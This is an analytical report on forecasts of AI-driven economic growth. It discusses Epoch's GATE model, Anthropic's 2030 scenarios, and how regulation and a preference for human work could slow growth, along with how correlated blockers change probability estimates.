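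The dates deserve little confidence. The late March 2026 draft includes a warning that its numbers may change, and they seem to have changed already. Earlier that month, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cited the paper's forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable after 2100.

Jones and Tonetti also describe how growth could stay constant instead of accelerating slowly. In a 2024 model by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu, automation raises machines' share of income, while improvements in the machines make their work cheaper and lower that share. The two effects can balance even when people still do much of the work. Growth could then settle at a constant rate, as in Peretto's model of competing firms.

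### Intermediate growth in Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's researchers have been more sympathetic to explosive growth than economists who expect modest gains from AI, but their simulation also produced intermediate growth. In their model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), investors put part of the economy's output into AI. This investment pays for more and better chips and better algorithms, which increase both the range of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers. The extra output then pays for more investment.

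*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, in the default version of its model, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of all economically useful tasks. Growth passes 30% when AI can do 50% to 70% of them. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that still need people hold back output, but the number of digital workers rises so quickly that growth is still very high.

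The two researchers don't believe the model's near-term predictions. It predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project.

They therefore added three frictions:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
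- Investors are unsure how far automation can go. They give a 50% chance that it will stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can reach 100%.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks at all.

With all three in place, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, about the same as East Asia's peak rates in the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation.

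This makes growth of 10% to 20% look ordinary for an economy partway through automation, but it doesn't show that growth would stay there. In the simplified economy with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks can only double output. Growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in about four years. To keep growing at such rates, the economy would have to keep automating, and in GATE this leads to explosive growth. The model therefore best supports a continuum if AI spreads slowly or automation stops partway.

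Adding more constraints on growth to the model could make the transition slower. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists several candidates for future versions, including regulations that keep AI out of certain occupations. It also notes that the model uses a single fixed number to represent how human and AI work combine, although the real relationship will vary between tasks and over time. However, Potlogea and Ho point out that GATE leaves out general technological progress, which would raise growth. They also worry that modelers could keep adding bottlenecks until the model gives an answer they find plausible. They conclude that forecasters should have only moderate confidence in either direction.

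### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, the research institute of the AI company Anthropic published newer simulations of the American economy up to 2030, which Charles Jones also worked on. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates AI's direct effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect by how often people use it for those tasks and by how much it saves each time.

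| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| US growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| US GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |

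The dollar figures are from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online tool where readers can enter their own assumptions. The growth figures are continuously compounded rates. Measured year over year, as elsewhere in this report, growth in the extreme scenario is about 16.6%.

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all tasks, and labour accounts for 60% of costs. Multiplying these two shares by a productivity gain of 0.8 in logarithms gives an increase of about 14% in the economy's overall productivity, close to the full model's 13.4%. AI also takes over work that people used to do, which makes machines more profitable and attracts investment. The capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI, and GDP 32% larger. Most of this gain arrives after 2027, so growth in the final year is very high.

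Korinek and colleagues say that their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited the $44 trillion figure at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank, Financial Express had to explain that it was not a forecast. Three scenarios also don't imply three peaks in the probability distribution of growth rates. The researchers could have chosen any values between those in the table, and the model would have given growth rates between 2.4% and 15.4%.

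They did something like this with a survey of 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, use and effects, running the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 10%. That range extends about twice as far above the median as below it, which is the skew we'd expect from multiplying several uncertain quantities. But it reflects differences of opinion among members of the public, many of whom may know little about AI, and doesn't show how unsure any one of them was.

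The model also leaves less room for explosive growth than the real economy might. It covers only cognitive work and leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. In the model, AI speeds up research only a little, and new ideas do not lead to further automation. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore cannot produce a singularity, so the lack of one in its results is not evidence that one won't happen.

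Some economists who reviewed an early draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible. Anthropic reports that more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The scenarios are most useful for showing that growth of 5% or 15% doesn't require strange assumptions. AI doing an eighth or a third of the economy's work would be enough, at least for a few years.

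### Whether bottlenecks only delay the jump

Besiroglu's main reply extends his argument that automation would not stop at 80% or 90% of tasks. If robots lag behind other AI, for example, manufactured goods will stay expensive, so investors will pay to automate manufacturing. He therefore expects difficult tasks to delay explosive growth but not prevent it. They could also make the change more sudden, since the largest gains come from automating the last tasks.

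Clancy agreed that high prices attract research but pointed out that they always have. Wages rose throughout the 20th century, which made it more and more profitable to replace workers with machines. The United States spent much more on research at the end of the century than at the beginning. Yet growth stayed at about 2%, so he thought Besiroglu's model must be missing something.

Besiroglu thinks AI will automate work differently from earlier machines. Engineers used to design each machine for a small part of production, and factories often needed expensive changes to use it. An AI system that could do anything a person can would take over many tasks at once and need fewer such changes. Developers can also make AI more capable by spending more on computing power, whereas earlier automation depended on the ingenuity of a limited number of engineers.

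Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the years since 1950 suggests that both men are partly right. Without further automation, most productivity growth would have disappeared, so the incentive to automate mattered a great deal. It kept growth going but didn't speed it up, as Clancy's example would predict for automation at about 1% a year. The same example implies that growth would rise if AI made automation several times faster.

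Besiroglu estimates that large-scale automation would take less than about three decades, which is compatible with many growth rates in the middle range. Suppose AI's share of tasks rises from 20% to 90% in 30 years. The share left to people falls from 80% to 10%, which means automating about 7% of the remaining tasks each year. In the extended version of Clancy's example, growth would then approach 14%. If the same change took 20 years, growth would approach 21%.

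Besiroglu also argued that even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated, automating the rest could raise output ten- to a hundredfold. Over 30 years, that is growth of 8% to 17% a year. To reach the usual threshold of 30% a year, the tenfold increase would have to happen in about nine years, or the hundredfold increase in less than 18.

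## How far regulation and work reserved for humans would slow growth

A quarter of all tasks could still be left to people even if machines were able to do all of them. The law would require people for some of these tasks, such as judging court cases and prescribing many medicines. Customers would insist on people for others. Chess programs play better than any person, yet the best human players still make money from tournaments because spectators want to watch people play. Similarly, some parents will want a human teacher, and some patients a human therapist.

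Regulation or work reserved for humans would add probability to growth near today's rate if it blocked AI's effect entirely, and to intermediate rates if it only weakened that effect. Whether the cause is law or preference, people keep some share of tasks, *f*, while everything else becomes abundant, so the same formula covers both.

### The gain from partial automation

Erdil and Besiroglu combine tasks in the same way as Jones and Tonetti, but write the formula in terms of the work that goes into each one:

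Y = A × (average of Iᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Iᵢ is the work going into task *i*, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. As before, a task with an unlimited supply contributes zero if σ is below 1.

Before AI, the economy spreads its total work, I, evenly over all tasks, and output is A × I. AI then supplies unlimited work on every task outside the share *f*. If the displaced workers stop working, each remaining task gets as much work as before. The average falls to *f* × I^ρ, which multiplies output by f^(1/ρ). If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/*f* times as much work, and output rises by that factor too:

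f^(1/ρ) × 1/f = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Suppose people keep a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third, so that ρ is −2. If AI does unlimited amounts of the other three quarters, the average falls to a quarter of its old value. Total output then only doubles, because ¼ to the power of −½ is 2. If the workers from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, four times as many people do that work, and output rises eightfold.

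In terms of σ, the gain is (1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)). Even if σ were zero, so that abundant goods could not replace scarce ones at all, the gain would still be 1/*f*. With *f* at one quarter, output would rise fourfold just because everyone was now doing the scarce quarter of the work.

The table shows Erdil and Besiroglu's results for two elasticities, with a column added for workers who do not move.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.33, workers do not move | σ = 0.33, workers move | σ = 0.71, workers move |
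|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2-fold | 8-fold | 128-fold |
| 10% | 3-fold | 32-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 5% | 4-fold | 89-fold | 36,000-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the top row too pessimistic at the lower elasticity. They think it more realistic that people would value 5% to 10% of current tasks only when done by other people, and that the elasticity is about 0.7. Output would then rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which they say is roughly how much GWP has grown since the Industrial Revolution. But Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate of the elasticity, so the pessimistic columns are close to what some growth economists expect.

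All these gains assume unlimited AI labour. If AI supplied no more than nine times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise at most about tenfold, even with every task automated. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, so the supply of chips would have to grow enormously before these gains were possible.

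### From a total gain to a growth rate

The formula gives a level effect, so the growth rate depends on how many years the change takes. These are average yearly rates from automation alone, with σ at one third.

| Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (people keep 25% of tasks, workers do not move) | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 8-fold (people keep 25%, workers move) | 23% | 11% | 5% |
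| 32-fold (people keep 10%, workers move) | 41% | 19% | 9% |

An economy that reserves a tenth of its tasks for people could thus have explosive growth or growth of 9%. Speed also explains how two judgements by Erdil and Besiroglu can both be true, though they seem to conflict. They say that leaving a quarter of tasks to people because AI can't be trusted to work unsupervised, with an elasticity of about one third, could quite plausibly block explosive growth. But when they discuss customers' preferences, they say growth would be explosive with the same numbers if the change took less than a decade. Steady growth of 30% a year would produce an eightfold gain in just under eight years.

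The averages also hide a steep rise in growth. Suppose AI takes over three quarters of all tasks at an even pace, and σ is one third. If this takes 20 years, growth climbs from about 6% in the first year to 23% in the last. If it takes ten years, growth climbs from 12% to 48% and exceeds 30% in the last two years. Growth from automation then stops because people keep the rest of the work, but the ten-year case would still meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

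### How much work would have to stay human

Solving the formula for *f* shows how large it must be to keep average growth below a chosen rate. The shares below are illustrative and assume that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Years the change takes | To stay below 30%, σ = 0.33 | To stay below 5%, σ = 0.33 | To stay below 30%, σ = 0.7 | To stay below 5%, σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
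| 10 | 17% | 72% | 46% | 86% |
| 20 | 3% | 52% | 21% | 75% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 27% | 4% | 56% |

If the change takes 20 years and the elasticity is low, reserving 3% of tasks for humans is enough to keep average growth out of the explosive range. Keeping it near today's rate would require reserving more than half of all tasks. Any share in between gives growth between 5% and 30%. So if regulation and reserved work do prevent explosive growth, the result is much more likely to be fast growth than growth near today's rate.

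The higher elasticity makes explosive growth harder to prevent. With Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred values, a 20-year transition to automation would produce explosive growth, and even a 40-year transition would bring average growth of 21% to 28%. They think automation would take at most about 30 to 40 years.

Older technologies took about that long to spread. The economist Michael Webb gave examples on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes*, by Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues (2023). Electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach half of their eventual users. Automatic telephone exchanges existed by 1892, but the number of human operators kept rising until 1920, and the last ones worked until about 1980, even though no law protected their jobs. AT&T, which had a monopoly, replaced the big-city exchanges before the small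 rural ones, where automation would have saved only one person's wages.

Licensing could slow growth further by limiting how many workers can move into the jobs reserved for humans. Webb pointed out that professional bodies decide who may practise medicine or law and how many people to admit each year. Suppose people keep a quarter of all tasks, σ is one third, and the number of people doing those tasks can only double. Output then rises fourfold instead of eightfold, which over 20 years is growth of 7% a year instead of 11%. If the professions admitted nobody new, growth would be under 4% a year. Rules about who may join a profession could therefore limit growth as much as rules about what AI may do.

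### Limits on building AI and limits on using it

Regulation could also stop developers from building the necessary AI. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could restrict or tax very large training runs, as they now restrict nuclear power. If that worked for long enough, it would be a blocker in the full sense. Banning AI from courtrooms, or requiring a person to supervise it in hospitals, would only raise *f*. A broad reading of copyright law would mainly slow the change, because developers would have less data, and their systems would earn less and so attract less investment.

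Limits on training look more practical now than they would have a decade or two ago, when some researchers expected a small team with a clever idea to build human-level AI on a few machines. Large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. On Hear This Idea, Besiroglu added that one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and essentially one company makes the chips, so regulators would have few firms to watch.

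These advantages shrink as training gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result in computer vision. One finds that it halves every 16 months, and the other every nine. Over ten years, the first rate would cut the computation needed to train a given system by a factor of about 180, and the second by about 10,000. Cheaper hardware would lower the cost further. The interviewer on Hear This Idea said that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had recently spent about $20 to train an equivalent of GPT-2, a language model that originally cost around $50,000 to train. To keep a limit effective, regulators would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. A human brain learns with very little energy and data, so there is no obvious point at which costs must stop falling.

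Besiroglu thought regulation was most likely to succeed through an early ban on large training runs, before anyone had shown how much the resulting AI could add to growth. He did not expect such a ban, and in 2024 he thought convincing demonstrations were already close. He expected regulation to delay explosive growth by "multiple years".

A delay of this kind need not reduce the growth rate. If a five-year ban ends and AI then takes over nine tenths of all tasks in ten years, growth still averages 41%. If regulation instead stretches those ten years to 15, growth averages 26%. A ban could even make the later change faster. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware costs halve about every two and a half years, so after a ten-year ban AI workers could cost a sixteenth as much to run. The saving would be smaller if the ban also discouraged investment in chips.

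### Whether restrictions would survive large gains

The main reason to doubt that restrictions would last is that they would cost too much. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI that can replace most workers to be worth far more than any other recent invention. Governments would want that income and would worry about rivals gaining a military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, and by "unlikely" they mean a probability of 10% to 33%.

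Their main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, British law banned the export of many machines and barred skilled workers from leaving to set up abroad. Six government departments took part. But officials found it hard to specify what to ban, and they left out some of the tools for making the machines, which manufacturers exported to continental Europe, the United States and Russia. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad, and skilled workers emigrated anyway. The policy came to look futile, and Britain repealed it.

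The episode is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology from its rivals for long. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Britain's government wanted the growth from machines and was trying to stop other countries from sharing it, not to slow the use of machines at home. A government that banned AI from its own hospitals would only need to inspect those hospitals, not catch smugglers.

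Nuclear power seems a closer match, since many countries have restricted or abandoned a clean source of energy even though doing so left them somewhat worse off. Besiroglu doubts that the comparison is very informative, because energy accounts for only about 5% of what the world spends on inputs to production, compared with 65% to 70% for labour. Demand for energy also responds weakly to price, so energy's share of the economy would shrink further if it became cheaper. Governments would therefore give up far more by restricting AI than they did by restricting nuclear power.

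This argument assumes that governments respond to the total gain, whereas Webb focuses on who would lose. His study of how exposed jobs were to different technologies found that robots mostly affected low-paid work and software mostly affected middle-paid work. Exposure to AI rises with pay and peaks at about the 88th percentile, among people such as lawyers and accountants. Many of these jobs are already heavily regulated, and groups like the American Medical Association are very effective at defending their members. Webb thought language models were already good enough in 2023 to prescribe medicines, but he expected doctors to resist letting them do it. Fast progress in AI would not change this because, as he told Rodriguez and colleagues, "you can always pass a bill to say no".

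Webb is more convincing than Erdil and Besiroglu about the next decade or two. A profession can keep privileges that cost everyone else more than they earn its members, because the members care a great deal and each customer loses only a little. In a slow transition with a low elasticity, reserving 3% of tasks for humans would prevent explosive growth, and licensed professions could plausibly do that share. They seem much less likely to do the half of all tasks needed to keep growth near today's rate.

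The cost of such privileges would also rise as everything else became cheap. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, called licensing and the custom of trusting only people as judges, jurors and legislators "transitional". Political systems have changed many times, and he expects that if AI makes them much more efficient, those that use it well will outcompete the others. He didn't say when this would happen. A barrier that lasted 30 years would be transitional in his sense, but it could still keep growth in the middle range throughout the period that most forecasts cover.

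### Whether more capable AI would bring tighter rules

As AI becomes more capable, restricting it would sacrifice more value, but people would also have more reasons to want restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu think that large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten governments into acting. Webb, who said he was no expert on the history, said that the American government had once classified almost all nuclear research practically overnight and could do the same with AI. He expected governments to do nothing by default, with a small chance that they would do something drastic.

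Job losses could have a similar effect. In the same 2026 interview as Trammell, Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, cited an essay by Andy Hall which says that a 2% rise in unemployment is enough to change politics completely. Imas expects the speed of the losses to matter. A sudden rise of two or three points would be a national emergency, and governments showed during the COVID-19 pandemic how fast they can respond to one. Between 1920 and 1940, by contrast, telephone operators lost their jobs so gradually that most moved into worse-paid work without any crisis.

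If Imas is right, the political response would be strongest when automation was fastest, which would make very high growth rates less likely without affecting slower growth. But he was talking mainly about payments to people who lose their jobs. If fast job losses led a government to compensate those people generously, it might face less pressure to restrict AI, and fast growth could continue.

Restrictions would also have to cover most of the world. Suppose that countries with half of GWP hold their growth to 3% a year, and the others grow at 30%. World growth is 16.5% in the first year. The faster countries make up more of GWP each year, so world growth reaches 27% by the tenth year. National restrictions would give a decade of intermediate growth, but only a lasting international agreement could keep GWP growth low. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could maintain one for several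 decades.

### What people will pay other people to do

A preference for human work could outlast any licensing law because no government has to enforce it. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same formula to this preference by treating the tasks as goods that people consume. If prices reflect how much people value a little more of each good, measured output rises in line with consumers' satisfaction, and the good that stays scarce limits the growth of both.

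In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes any good or service that people value partly because a person made or provided it. He told Patel that performers such as ballerinas are the wrong example, because the sector could include ordinary jobs. A doctor, for instance, fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. AI could do everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and if patients paid extra for a human doctor to do those two things, the job would still exist.

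Imas described an experiment that measured this preference with real money. He and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for an art print, telling some that a person had made it and others that AI had. When only one copy existed, people offered much more for the human print. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human print fell a lot, while offers for the AI print stayed the same. Imas thinks buyers felt a connection with the artist that a large print run broke.

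The result shows that some people will pay more for human work even when the product is the same. It also suggests a limit on the size of the relational sector, since the premium shrank when the work was no longer exclusive. A tutor or therapist gives each client individual attention and might keep more of the premium than an artist who sells hundreds of prints. But *f* depends on what share of income people would spend on human work if everything else were cheap, and a premium for one print doesn't show that. Imas says economists lack the data. To get it, they would have to ask people what they would pay for a service with and without a person in each part of it.

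MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?*, a reprint of Imas's essay, reports that Starbucks is reversing some automation and hiring more baristas for each shop because hospitality makes customers happier. This might show that customers want to be served by people, or only that the machines were not very good. AI that matched a barista in every way would be a better test.

Preferences could also change. Some people told Imas that customers will come to see AI therapists as better once they are used to the technology. He is not sure they are wrong, but he suspects that the desire for human company has deep evolutionary roots. Besides, people without that desire would be less likely to find a partner and have children.

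### Whether the relational sector would hold back growth

Imas thinks the relational sector could become most of the economy. On the podcast Justified Posteriors (Empiricrafting, *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*), he compared the coming change to the one that began in the 1860s, when machines took over farming and people spent the savings on services. If automation is slow enough for the economy to adjust, he expects spending to shift next towards goods that people value because a person made them.

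In the formula, such a shift slows growth because people end up spending nearly everything on the tasks that remain human, and output can then grow only as fast as human work does. By that point, output has already risen eightfold or 32-fold, so a large relational sector is compatible with explosive growth before then.

Trammell expects the sector to stay small. He asked Patel's listeners to imagine a Mongolian economist several centuries ago, who might have predicted that automation would soon give people all the yurts, yoghurt and horse transport they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people kept inventing new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. If AI also produces a steady stream of new goods, people will keep spending on machine-made products, and the formula will underestimate growth because its list of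 tasks is fixed. Trammell calls this his central prediction but accepts that it could go either way.

He acknowledges that his historical evidence is limited because no industry has yet automated its whole supply chain. In the United States, about half of what people pay for computers and electronics still goes to workers along the supply chain. Past spending on new products therefore paid many workers, and nobody has seen how consumers divide their money when one kind of good needs no human work.

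Investment could further reduce how much work reserved for humans slows growth. People may want a human barista, but hardly anyone cares whether a person built the chip factory they own shares in. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could spend his fortune on personal services but keeps most of it in Meta, which builds data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of owning more capital will save more than others, so they will own most of the wealth in the long run. Imas replied that returns on capital would fall if most people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, and that the rich would then spend more and invest less. That adjustment could take decades, during which new data centres would still count in full towards GWP.

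Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely (a 1% to 10% chance) that preferences for human work will block explosive growth. That estimate seems fair for a transition of about ten years, because even at an elasticity of one third, people would have to reserve more than a sixth of all tasks for humans to prevent such growth. The estimate is probably too low for a transition of 20 years or more at the same elasticity. A preference for human teachers, carers and doctors could easily cover 3% of tasks, which would keep average growth below 30% a year, though still several times today's rate.

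## How dependence between considerations changes the forecast

Regulation and the preference for human work are two of nine objections to explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu review. For each one, they estimate the chance that it would block explosive growth if AI can replace most human workers. They rate five objections "unlikely" to block it and four "very unlikely". These ratings stand for the probability ranges below.

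| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation limits the building or use of AI | 10% to 33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs can't grow fast enough | 10% to 33% |
| Automation takes too long | 10% to 33% |
| AI systems can't be trusted to do what people want | 10% to 33% |
| Official statistics fail to record the growth | 10% to 33% |
| Research turns out to be harder than expected | 1% to 10% |
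| People prefer goods and services made by people | 1% to 10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1% to 10% |
| The laws of physics limit output | 1% to 10% |

These ratings are judgements. Erdil and Besiroglu base the one for scarce inputs partly on history. Growth sped up about thirtyfold after the agricultural era before slow population growth stopped it from accelerating further. If a new bottleneck appears about once in every thirtyfold acceleration, a standard statistical rule gives a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu lower this figure because measured returns to labour and capital are well above the 0.68 that their model requires, and because a fast-growing supply of AI workers could raise growth for a while even if some other input were scarce.

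The rating therefore already reflects an assumption about how cheap AI workers will be. Someone who expects them to be expensive should raise this rating and several others.

The simplest way to combine the nine ratings is to multiply the chances that each objection fails to block explosive growth. Using the midpoint of every range gives a 24% chance of explosive growth, using the bottom gives 57%, and using the top gives 9%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate 33% to 66% and reject anything under 20%, so the midpoint result is much closer to the estimates they reject than to even odds.

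### Multiplying without independence

Simple multiplication treats the objections as independent, meaning that whether one holds has no bearing on whether the others do. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against this and give the correct formula. If the objections are A₁ to Aₙ, and an objection "fails" when it doesn't block explosive growth, then

P(at least one blocks) = 1 − P(A₁ fails) × P(A₂ fails, given that A₁ fails) × … × P(Aₙ fails, given that A₁ to Aₙ₋₁ fail)

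If the objections tend to fail together, the probability that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, is higher than it would be under independence. The product of these probabilities is then larger, so the chance that something blocks explosive growth is smaller.

Suppose there are five possible blockers to explosive growth, each with a 20% chance of holding, and growth becomes explosive if none holds. If the blockers are independent, the chance of explosive growth is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

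Now suppose all five blockers depend on one unknown fact about AI, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. If it is favourable, each blocker has a 5% chance of holding. Otherwise, each has a 35% chance. The average is still 20%, so a forecaster who considered the blockers one at a time would give the same answers as before. But the chance that none holds is now (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵)/2, or 44%.

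The formula gives the same result step by step. The chance that the first blocker fails is 80%. If it fails, the unknown fact is more likely to be favourable, so the chance that the second fails is 83%. The chances for the remaining three are 85%, 88% and 90%, and multiplying all five gives 44%.

| How the five blockers are related | Chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|
| No two ever hold at once | 0% |
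| Independent | 33% |
| Each has a 5% or 35% chance, depending on a common cause | 44% |
| They all hold or all fail | 80% |

Five ratings of 20% are therefore compatible with any forecast from 0% to 80%. In the third row, the correlation between any two blockers is only 0.14, but even that changes the forecast noticeably.

Dependence between the nine objections can also bring the forecast closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion, but only if the dependence is strong. Suppose AI is equally likely to be powerful or weak. If it is powerful, each of the five more serious objections has a 5% chance of blocking explosive growth, and each of the other four has a 1% chance. If it is weak, the chances are 38% and 10%. These average to the midpoints of the ranges, but the chance of explosive growth is 40%, up from 24% if the objections are independent. It would reach 50% only if the objections were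 almost certain to fail when AI is powerful.

Even odds are easier to reach with lower ratings. Chances of 15% and 3% fit the same verbal categories and give 39% if the considerations are independent. A common cause could raise this to the high forties. If widespread automation has an 80% chance, the even odds in the paper's introduction require a probability of about 62% conditional on that automation. Independent considerations can't produce 62%, even with every rating at the bottom of its range.

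### What the blockers have in common

Erdil and Besiroglu think the most plausible common cause is the problem-solving power of many AI systems, each at least as capable as a person, working in parallel for long periods. If that power is great, the systems will find ways around both scarce materials and slow experiments, so evidence that one bottleneck is minor is also evidence that others are. If it is small, investors gain less from automation and will spend less on it, governments lose less by regulating AI, and developers feel less urgency about making it trustworthy.

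Nobody has measured this power. Erdil and Besiroglu ask how much more economically valuable a person would be with a brain ten times larger or faster, but leave the question open. They suggest, as a rough intuition, that a brain twice as large might be four times as valuable, but say this could be naive.

At the end of his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy connected the same unknown to how far forecasters should trust their models. He doubted that pure reasoning could predict an economy transformed by AI. If it could, he said, a technology with far more intelligence would have a powerful tool for remaking the world. If reasoning can't predict that much, AI's effects may be slower and smaller. On this view, an economist who distrusts growth models has some reason to expect less from AI.

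The elasticity of substitution is the other common cause that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss. It determines how much growth slows when regulation, untrustworthy AI or a preference for human work leaves tasks to people. In a 20-year transition, the share of tasks left to people that prevents explosive growth is about 3% at an elasticity of 0.33 and 21% at 0.7.

Suppose each of these three obstacles has an even chance of keeping 5% of tasks for people, and the elasticity is equally likely to be 0.33 or 0.7. At the low value, any one obstacle prevents explosive growth, and the chance of avoiding all three is one in eight. At the high value, growth is explosive even if all three obstacles occur and keep 15% of tasks for people. The overall chance of explosive growth is therefore 56%. A forecaster who gave each obstacle a separate 25% chance of preventing explosive growth, and multiplied the three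 75% chances that it doesn't, would get 42%.

### Whether powerful AI makes regulation less likely

Most of the other blockers become weaker if AI is powerful, but regulation might become stronger. Ari Allyn-Feuer, then at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, then at OpenAI, argued this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay contest entry about how soon AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They expect the odds of regulation to "rise massively" if such AI is on its way, because people would fear for their jobs and governments would worry about national security.

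They give regulation a 30% chance of derailing this kind of AI before 2043, and AI itself a 10% chance of causing a delay, for example if an expensive superintelligent system advised people to slow down. They also think war would become more likely, because a country that fell behind might expect to lose its export markets and military power.

In the five-blocker example, the total changes by about nine percentage points depending on which direction regulation moves. In the table, the other four blockers stay at 5% if AI is powerful and 35% if it is weak.

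| Chance that regulation blocks, if AI is powerful / weak | Explosive growth if AI is powerful | Explosive growth if AI is weak | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 35% | 77% | 12% | 44% |
| 20% / 20% | 65% | 14% | 40% |
| 35% / 5% | 53% | 17% | 35% |

If regulation moves in the opposite direction from the other blockers, the gap between the two states' chances of explosive growth also narrows, from 65 percentage points in the top row to 36 in the bottom row.

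Clancy's criticism of Besiroglu's arguments about regulation supports the top row. Besiroglu had argued that the gains from AI would be too large for governments to give up, and that automation might weaken workers' political influence. In their exchange, Clancy replied that both arguments assume AI is very powerful. If it turned out weaker, perhaps because training data were hard to gather, governments would have less reason to remove restrictions. Regulation would therefore be most likely to stay in place when other bottlenecks did too.

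His point also means that a low rating for regulation may apply only to powerful AI. Suppose the 20% in the middle row is right for powerful AI but the figure for weak AI should be 50%. The overall chance of explosive growth would then fall only from 40% to 37%, because the other four blockers would usually prevent it anyway if AI is weak.

The direction probably depends on the kind of rule. Existing licensing laws survive most easily when AI offers little that people would miss. An emergency ban on large training runs is more likely if AI looks powerful enough to frighten governments. If these effects roughly cancel, the middle row is the best guess.

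The same doubt applies to whether people can trust AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu expect developers to take longer to make AI trustworthy if it is weak, because the problem would seem less urgent. But more capable systems could be harder to supervise. If this blocker and regulation both moved in the opposite direction from the other three blockers, the total would be 31%, slightly lower than under independence.

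### Long chains of steps

For growth to become explosive, every blocker has to fail, so the forecast is a chain of required steps. Forecasters have used such chains for other questions about AI and have argued about whether the resulting probabilities are too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders break their forecast into ten steps, including a 60% chance that someone invents the right algorithms, a 16% chance that the cost of running the AI equivalent of one worker falls below $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that production of chips and power expands enough. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and the product of all ten is 0.4%.

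They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and that a forecaster might overlook other routes to the same outcome or not raise the later probabilities enough to reflect the success of the earlier steps. They believe they made neither mistake. For instance, they assume that a world on the way to such AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does.

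Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, but the probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose each of ten steps has a 58% chance taken by itself, which is the geometric mean of those ten estimates. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.4%. If a common cause makes every step 35% likely or every step 81% likely, with even odds, the chance is 6%, about fourteen times as high. In that case, the next step is 67% likely after one success and 79% likely after four. A forecaster has to imagine those four successes and then raise the fifth estimate by 21 percentage points, and it would be easy to raise it too little.

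This doesn't show that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the mistake. Their lowest probability, for running costs, relies partly on the physics of computer chips, which inventing the right algorithms wouldn't change. Still, the final probability is very sensitive to the inputs. It would be about 10% if their geometric mean were 79% instead of 58%.

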